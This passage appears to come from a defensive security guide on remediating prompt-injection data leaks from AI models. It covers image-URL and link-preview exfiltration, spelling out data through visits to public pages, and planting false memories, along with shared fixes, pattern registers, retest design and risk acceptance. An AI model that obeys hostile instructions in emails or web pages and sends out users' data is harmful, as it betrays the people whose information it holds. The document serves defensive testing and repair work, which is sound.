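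This is a much stronger check, but an attacker can still make the agent spell out data by visiting addresses that are already public. If the attacker's site has a page for each letter and digit, the order of the agent's visits reveals the text. In July 2026, Willison described a similar attack on Claude's tool for fetching web pages, in which a researcher obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The tool could follow links on pages it had fetched, and Anthropic fixed the problem by removing that ability.

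Rehberger suggests in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that an agent shouldn't visit the same address twice in a session, though he expects small leaks would remain possible. An attacker with 100 indexed pages, one for each digit in each position, could still receive a ten-digit phone number without the agent visiting any page twice.

The image block for SA-07 avoids these problems as long as the company's image server never fetches outside addresses. PromptArmor gave Notion, the maker of a note-taking app, similar advice about its image server.

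### One shared repair or many local ones

Suppose the company has 12 assistants. It could block outside images in a display component that all 12 use, or ask each team to change its own application.

| | Shared component | Separate repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One change, but a fault could disrupt all 12, so testing takes longer | The most exposed assistant can have its repair the same day; the last may wait months |
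| Coverage | Every application that uses the component | Every application that somebody remembered |
| Exceptions | One team can review them all, but an address permitted for one assistant may be open to all | Each assistant permits only what it needs, but nobody sees the full list |
| Effect of one mistake | All 12 leak | One leaks |

A shared repair is better than separate repairs for most companies because one retest can find a fault and one correction can remove it. A faulty shared repair exposes every assistant, but the expected number exposed is the same as with separate repairs. If each repair has a 5% chance of being faulty, a shared repair has a 5% chance of exposing all 12 assistants, while 12 independent repairs have a 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, chance of exposing at least one. The expected number of exposed assistants is 0.6 in both cases.

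Separate repairs also tend to arrive in stages. PromptArmor reported the Superhuman leak on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday, but patches for other parts of its products followed on 18 December and 11 January. PromptArmor praised this response, yet it still took weeks, so a slower company could leave some products exposed for months.

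A shared repair protects only the applications that use it. Rehberger warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about the address check and so not adopt it. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Codex could leak emails through an image address that led to Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* doesn't give the cause, but the image address contained the victim's emails, so that address could not have been in a public index. Either Codex didn't apply the check to that image or the check failed.

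Exceptions can weaken a shared repair too. Salesforce made its list of trusted addresses compulsory for its AI agents, but administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An administrator in a hurry could allow a whole domain just to load one picture from it.

For SA-07, the company should add a block to the shared component after the same-day block in the support assistant. It can remove the local block once the shared one passes a retest.

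### Keeping a pattern register

A pattern register lists each remediation pattern, the applications it covers and any exceptions. It lets the company check whether a new finding affects other systems without relying on anyone's memory. Each pattern needs an owner who can see every application and chase the teams responsible for them. This is an example for the image block, owned by the head of the web platform team:

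| Application | Do the conditions hold? | Status | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Yes | Repaired; last retest 20 November 2026 | None |
| Contract assistant | Yes; it uses the same preview | Repaired through the shared component; retest due | None |
| Sales assistant | Mostly; staff need photos from one supplier | Repaired with an exception | The supplier's photo server until 31 March 2027, approved by the head of sales |
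| Staff chatbot in Slack | No; Slack controls the display | Not covered; needs another repair | Not applicable |

The sales exception should include evidence that outsiders can't store data on the supplier's server, read its logs or use it to forward requests. It should also have an end date, because the company may stop using the supplier and forget that the address is still allowed.

Blocking images in the company's own software wouldn't stop the Slack chatbot from leaking data, because Slack fetches the page behind a link to show a preview. A hijacked chatbot could post a link that contains private data, and the preview would send the data out before anyone clicked. Willison (2024) cites Rehberger's observation that an app can turn off previews for the messages it posts to Slack. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed to the same leak by default when used through Telegram.

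After each new finding, the owner should search for variants by checking which other applications share each step of the attack path. When PromptArmor investigated Superhuman, for example, it also examined related products and found similar image leaks in Superhuman Go and Grammarly. These findings had the same repair but different severities. Grammarly's leak was less serious because the AI appeared to process only the user's open document and questions, while Superhuman Go could read web pages and connected inboxes together, so a hostile page could reach private email.

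Public reports about other companies' products should also prompt a search. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (5 December 2026) reported three similar attack methods under the name ReLeak. A company with its own email assistant should check whether any of them would work there, even if it doesn't use Copilot.

### Designing a retest

A retest has to show that the attack no longer works and that people can still use the system. For SA-07, it would have four parts.

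| Part | What the team does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Sends the same hostile email again | No customer data reaches the test server |
| Variants | Changes the wording and the way of writing the image address, and opens drafts on every screen | The same |
| Other routes | Tries links, link previews, the reply text and every permitted address | The same, or a recorded remaining risk |
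| Ordinary work | Runs 100 genuine emails, with personal details removed, before and after the repair | Staff can answer as many as before |

Retesting with variants matters because an old attack can fail for reasons unrelated to a repair. When Rehberger retested Google AI Studio in 2024, his earlier tricks worked only sporadically, but a direct request for an HTML image worked. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* adds that this weakness might have existed all along, since Google had no policy to stop images from contacting other domains. A tester who tried only the earlier tricks, and only a few times, might have closed the finding.

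The team should check the receiving server for requests rather than look for an image on the screen. Copilot's defence against SearchLeak turned hostile image code into harmless text only after the assistant had finished writing, when the browser had already requested the image. A screenshot of the finished answer would have made the defence appear to work.

Testing ordinary work also protects the repair. OpenAI says overly strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. If the image block hides photos the sales team needs every day, someone will probably ask for a broad exception.

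### How many clean trials are enough

The number of trials needed depends on whether the control relies on a model's judgement. With the image block, a test image either triggers a request or doesn't, so one check for each screen and each way of writing an address is usually enough.

A filter or a retrained model needs many more trials. If an attack still works 1% of the time, the chance that 299 independent attempts all fail is just under 5%. The team therefore needs about 300 trials with no successful attacks to show with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 1%. To make the same claim after one successful attack, the team has to plan for 473 trials from the start.

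It takes far fewer trials to establish that a change had some effect. The true success rate of the SA-07 email was probably at least 48%, and at that rate five failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. Five clean trials are therefore good evidence of an improvement, but the attack could still work up to 45% of the time.

The team needs about 300 different wordings to support a claim about how the repair handles new ones, and they need to be written in varied ways by someone who knows how the repair works.

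Even then, a 1% failure rate may be too high. If the attacker emails the assistant about each of the 800 customers on his list, that rate would expose about eight. A clean result from 300 trials is therefore a poor reason to remove the image block or leave the lookup tool unrestricted.

### What should trigger a fresh test

When the model changes, the team should fully repeat any test whose result depends on the old model's judgement. The image block needs only the quick check. If an assistant gains a tool, the team should search again for ways for data to leave and for harmful actions. A new permission may greatly increase the loss even if the attack path stays the same, so the team should also reassess severity.

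Tests of an application with memory need to continue into a new session. After ChatGPT gained a memory feature in 2024, Rehberger showed that a hostile website could store an instruction to send all the user's later conversations to an attacker. Before that, the image leak had affected one conversation at a time. OpenAI closed the image route in the Mac app that September, but a website could still plant false memories.

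It is better to fix a leak before another change makes it serious. In Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes a data leak through images in Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in notebooks. He reported it before Colab's assistant could read the notebook, because he expected Google to add that feature. Google fixed the leak first, so hostile text in a notebook could still mislead the assistant but couldn't use an image to send the notebook's contents out.

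Some repairs fail even when the application hasn't changed, as Salesforce's did when its domain expired, so the register's owner should also check every permitted address on a fixed schedule, perhaps quarterly.

### Recording the risk that remains

Some risk will remain after most repairs. The written record of its acceptance should state what could still happen, why the company isn't preventing it, who accepted the risk, when the acceptance ends and which changes would cancel it sooner. For SA-07, it might read:

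> A hostile email can still make a draft reply wrong or misleading. We accept this risk because staff approve every reply and a stronger repair would remove individually written drafts. The head of customer support has accepted it until 30 June 2027, but the acceptance ends immediately if the assistant can send replies without approval.

OpenAI's early decision on ChatGPT shows why the acceptance of a risk should have conditions. When the company declined to fix the image leak in 2023, ChatGPT had no long-term memory for an attacker to exploit. OpenAI later changed its mind, but a conditional acceptance would have required a new decision before each risky feature was released, whether or not an outsider kept complaining.

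PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* notes that Google warns users about similar risks in its code editor Antigravity, and Willison reports that Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that earned no bounty. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) described another such attack, which combined a hostile web page, the agent's access to the terminal and images in the chat. A warning helps users decide what to connect, but it doesn't make the attack harder. A company that accepts a risk should still take reports of new variants, because one may cause a much larger loss than the version it accepted.

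### Flaws in a supplier's product or in several products

A company can repair all its own screens and still leak data through a supplier's screen. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer loaded images from the output of its customers' applications. Opening a flagged conversation to investigate it could therefore send the data to the attacker. After PromptArmor published the flaw, OpenAI confirmed it and began working on a fix.

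The company can't change the supplier's page, but it can tell staff to open those logs only in a browser that blocks outside images. The finding should stay open under an internal owner, with the supplier's case number and a date for asking about progress. If it is marked only "waiting for supplier", it could stay open for weeks. Rehberger asked OpenAI several times about the windows.net gap in the month before he published it and got no update.

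A supplier can also repair every customer's system at once. For example, Microsoft fixed a chain of Copilot flaws called CoSnitch on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Customers usually can't inspect such a change, so they should repeat their tests after the supplier announces it.

When a flaw affects several vendors, telling one of them may not help the others. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations don't pass on reports by default, so whoever discovers the flaw has to contact each affected vendor. FLARE-AI's shared routing is meant to solve this problem. Without it, a repair can spread slowly, as it has among coding assistants. More than a year after GitHub fixed Copilot Chat, Rehberger found a similar image leak in Cline, which was still open when he published Embrace The Red's *Cline*.

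A commissioned red team needs its client's permission before it contacts other vendors. It should also ask those vendors to agree on a publication date, because an account of one repaired product can help attackers exploit products that haven't been repaired. PromptArmor described the Google Forms route in Superhuman on 12 January 2026, and the same route still worked in Codex in April.
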